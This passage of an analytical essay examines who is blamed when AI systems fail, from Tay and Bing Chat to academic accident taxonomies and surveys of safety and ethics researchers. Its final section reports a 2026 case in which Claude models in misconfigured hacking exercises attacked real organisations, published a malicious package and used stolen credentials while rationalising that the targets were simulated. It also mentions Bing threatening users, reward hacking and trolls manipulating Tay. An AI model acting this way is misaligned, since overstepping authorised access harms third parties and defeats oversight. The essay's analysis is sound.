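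Yampolskiy, however, was at least as hard on designers over the trolls as any of Microsoft's critics. He wrote that his list left out failures due to hacking or other intentional causes, yet he included Tay, so he either rejected Microsoft's story of a coordinated attack or didn't think about it. He also endorsed the view that a safety mechanism doesn't work if it can't withstand malicious people.

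Bing's chatbot gave this camp a better example in February 2023, because it threatened people who hadn't told it what to say. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected some of the conversations on the discussion site LessWrong under the title "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". A misaligned system pursues something other than what its makers want. But Hubinger's main conclusion was that Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have done a surprisingly bad job of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, since ChatGPT had not failed in the same ways or as severely.

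That comparison also supports the other camp. If OpenAI's own chatbot behaved better, the companies could probably have made Bing behave better, and Bing's threats are evidence of haste more than of a problem nobody could have solved.

### Whether Tay was an accident

People concerned with catastrophic risk often divide the dangers of AI into unintended accidents and deliberate misuse. This seemingly neutral division settles part of the blame in advance, because misuse always has a culprit, while an accident can seem to have none.

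Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, did much to establish the idea of an AI accident. Their paper came out three months after Tay's failure, when Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked at Google. In an accident, they wrote, a designer has a task in mind but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". They illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

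- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns points for seeing no mess, so it shuts off its vision.
- **Oversight:** it can't ask people about every object it might throw away.
- **Unsafe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Unfamiliar conditions:** it uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office.

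"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not mention Tay. Its closest remark was that a language model might produce offensive text that it confidently rated as harmless.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traced accidents to "poor design" and to carelessness about how a system learns, so calling a failure an accident did not clear its designers of blame. But the paper preferred to look for general causes that make the right goal hard to choose, rather than treat a badly chosen goal as a sign of one designer's incompetence.

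Treating a chatbot's failure as an example of a general unsolved problem makes sense for a researcher, since one solution may improve many systems. It is less helpful to someone the chatbot has insulted, because the company can point to the unsolved problem and say little about its own decisions, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3.

Amodei and colleagues put privacy, fairness, security and abuse in a short list of related topics near the end of their paper, though they called research on these topics urgent. This arrangement separates a chatbot's racism from its safety, a division that doesn't fit Tay well. The table applies their headings to what went wrong.

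| What went wrong | Where it would belong in *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|
| Trolls exploited the "repeat after me" command | Security: an adversary attacks a legitimate system |
| A user got Tay to insult Zoë Quinn | Abuse: an adversary uses a system to attack someone |
| Tay called Hitler "the inventor of atheism", probably because of badly filtered text | Accident: poorly curated training data |
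| Tay repeatedly demeaned women and minorities | Fairness |
| Microsoft switched Tay back on by mistake | No obvious heading |

A researcher who studied only the accident in this table would examine an odd sentence about Ricky Gervais and miss the most likely cause of most of Tay's worst posts.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, explicitly included blame in their classification, dividing failures into accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious. They count a failure as accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have, and perhaps should have, but didn't.

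They classed Tay's failure as accidental and preventable with some difficulty, and traced it to the concept or design stage. Their test for the concept stage is whether the product was a good idea in the first place.

The label "accidental" for Tay's failure is hard to defend, given the Coca-Cola prank and Peter Lee's admission of an oversight. It also fits badly with Scott and Yampolskiy's other classifications. They used "negligent" for image software that labelled black people as gorillas, although they thought that failure was harder to prevent than Tay's. They used "malicious" for people fooling a Domino's Pizza app with fake pictures of pizza, and both "accidental" and "malicious" for the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

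By the paper's definitions, Tay should probably also have had two labels, negligent for Microsoft and malicious for the trolls. The paper warns, however, that such judgments are partly subjective.

### What the word "accident" excuses

Critics from both camps have attacked the division into accidents and misuse, and they make surprisingly similar complaints.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found the categories of misuse and accident useful but objected that they draw attention to the last step before the harm, which is the user's action in misuse and the system's behavior in an accident. Governments then concentrate on punishing bad users or making engineers more careful, although the important decisions may have come much earlier.

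Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the fatal Uber crash that Elish also discussed as their example. Later investigations showed that the car could have braked in time if engineers had not turned off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A different engineer in the same position might have done the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this focus on circumstances a "structural" view of risk, and compare it to asking why a slope had become so steep instead of what set off the avalanche.

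They don't mention Tay, where the last step before a failure was usually a troll's message. The structural view fits Bing even better, because Microsoft was open about the competition. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes Satya Nadella as saying at Bing's launch that "a race starts today" and that Microsoft would move fast. A company in a race has a reason to skip tedious tests, such as having an employee talk to the chatbot for two hours.

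*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), written from the side concerned with present harms, compared three of the five problems with real failures. It also used the Uber crash, drawing on the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates crashes. Uber's managers could check afterwards whether their test drivers had been paying attention, but they "rarely did so", and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Press reports had focused instead on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

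Raji and Dobbe point out that companies such as Uber were in effect testing unfinished products on the public. Everyone expected the products to fail sometimes, so the real fault was the lack of adequate protection when they did. Raji and Dobbe don't mention Tay, but their argument applies directly to Lee's defence that some misuse only comes to light in public.

They also object to measuring failure against what the designer intended, because a system can hurt people while doing what its makers want. Their example is Netflix, which released customers' film records for a contest to improve its recommendations and faced a lawsuit over privacy. The Korean chatbot Luda is similar because Scatter Lab deliberately put private messages into it, so the harm to the people who had written them came from neither an accident nor misuse by Luda's users.

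A few weeks before the Bing scandal, Krueger (2023), a researcher who worries about human extinction, made the complaint about blame more bluntly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who developed and released the technology, when they should have known better. "Failing to predict the particular failure mode encountered is no excuse," he wrote. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, the computer ethicists who criticised Tay's release, had said almost the same about not knowing what a program will do.

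Krueger's readers on LessWrong were not convinced. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural", rather than "accident", sounded as if no particular person or company had done wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought a harsher word such as "recklessness" might backfire, because engineers would notice that they didn't feel reckless and conclude that the danger was small.

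Byrnes also defended the distinction itself. He wrote that newcomers tend to assume any AI catastrophe must have a villain who wanted it, so they need a word for a catastrophe that nobody wanted. Krueger granted that Amodei and colleagues were probably right to simplify for that purpose.

Shah and Byrnes are right that, in ordinary English, people can be to blame for accidents, but researchers don't always use the word that way. Scott and Yampolskiy defined an accidental failure as one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and applied the label to Tay. Krueger's worry was therefore realistic, at least for one widely known chatbot failure.

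### Studies of the split

The dispute over the 2023 pause letter made the two camps look further apart than many of their members were. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signers of the letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signers.

Most of these signatories did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and hardly any thought a six-month pause would happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, said he had disagreed with "almost every line". Many were more worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. A few, such as the software specialist James Koppel, worried mainly about human extinction.

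Several signers blamed the makers, much as Tay's critics had. "All of this is just bad engineering," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way of building bridges doesn't just build one and let the public try it. Others put more weight on competition. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought the companies had no wish to destroy the world but didn't trust one another to slow down.

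The study covers a small group. Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec approached contributed, and those who disliked parts of the letter may have been especially keen to explain why they had signed it. The study also leaves out everyone who refused to sign. Even so, it shows that signing the letter was a poor indication of which harms a person cared about.

Researchers can partly test the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments in which more than 10,000 people read headlines about AI. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, and others described present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

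The public can apparently worry about both near-term and catastrophic risks. But the critics of the pause letter were also concerned about what researchers study, what donors fund and what legislators find time to regulate. Time and money are limited in a way that worry isn't, and an experiment with headlines can't measure how people divide them.

The best evidence of a real division comes from counting who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

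They then took the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written together. About 83 percent of the links joined people in the same category. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 percent of the pairs with one author in safety and one in ethics. When they kept the network but shuffled the category labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent.

The two fields are therefore further apart than expected by chance, but the gap in that last comparison is modest. Just over half of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both fields, so the 83 percent figure must also depend heavily on how one counts their collaborations.

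Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics. But with the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still about 53 percent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few researchers writing with many others, which would be true without any dispute between the fields.

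The study can't show that Tay, or the argument over blame, caused the division, because its data begin four years after Tay. The two main complaints that Roytburg and Miller describe also don't concern whether users or designers are at fault when a chatbot fails. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers find many of the ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into software.

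### A misconfigured test and a reckless model

In 2026 a dispute arose in which the blame could fall on the people who had set up a test or on the model they were testing, but not on trolls, because none were involved.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been doing hacking exercises, built by an outside partner, in which they had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because someone had misconfigured the environment.

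Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures. The models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation, which put most of the blame on the faulty set-up. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) again attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's environment.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew the earlier explanation. The company said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

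In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic tested that statement by rerunning the model from points midway through the episode with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model admitted more often that it might be doing harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but something about being in the middle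 of the task changed how it interpreted the evidence.

The other incidents support different conclusions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, so here the people who wrote the exercise seem to have contributed more to the outcome. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, though in most reruns it carried on.

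Anthropic accepts both explanations. It believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned, and that a model should behave properly even when other protections fail. A separate incident supports the second point. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so misconfiguration was not to blame.

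An outside partner had built the faulty exercises, but Anthropic had trained the models. By attributing more of the fault to the models' conduct, Anthropic therefore moved the blame closer to itself, although this may sound like blaming a machine. It wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious, and that it could not find a single cause in the training.

Both camps can find support in the assessment. Someone worried about catastrophe can point out that the developer could not fully explain its own model, and that newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated replications, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Someone who thinks like Raji and Dobbe can point out that a company let its models practise hacking without the usual safeguards, on a connection nobody had checked, and did not find a January incident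 until August.

The assessment also weakens the more alarming reading, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. This is a company's judgment of its own product, but Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, examine the records and question its staff. Microsoft never gave outsiders that kind of access to Tay.
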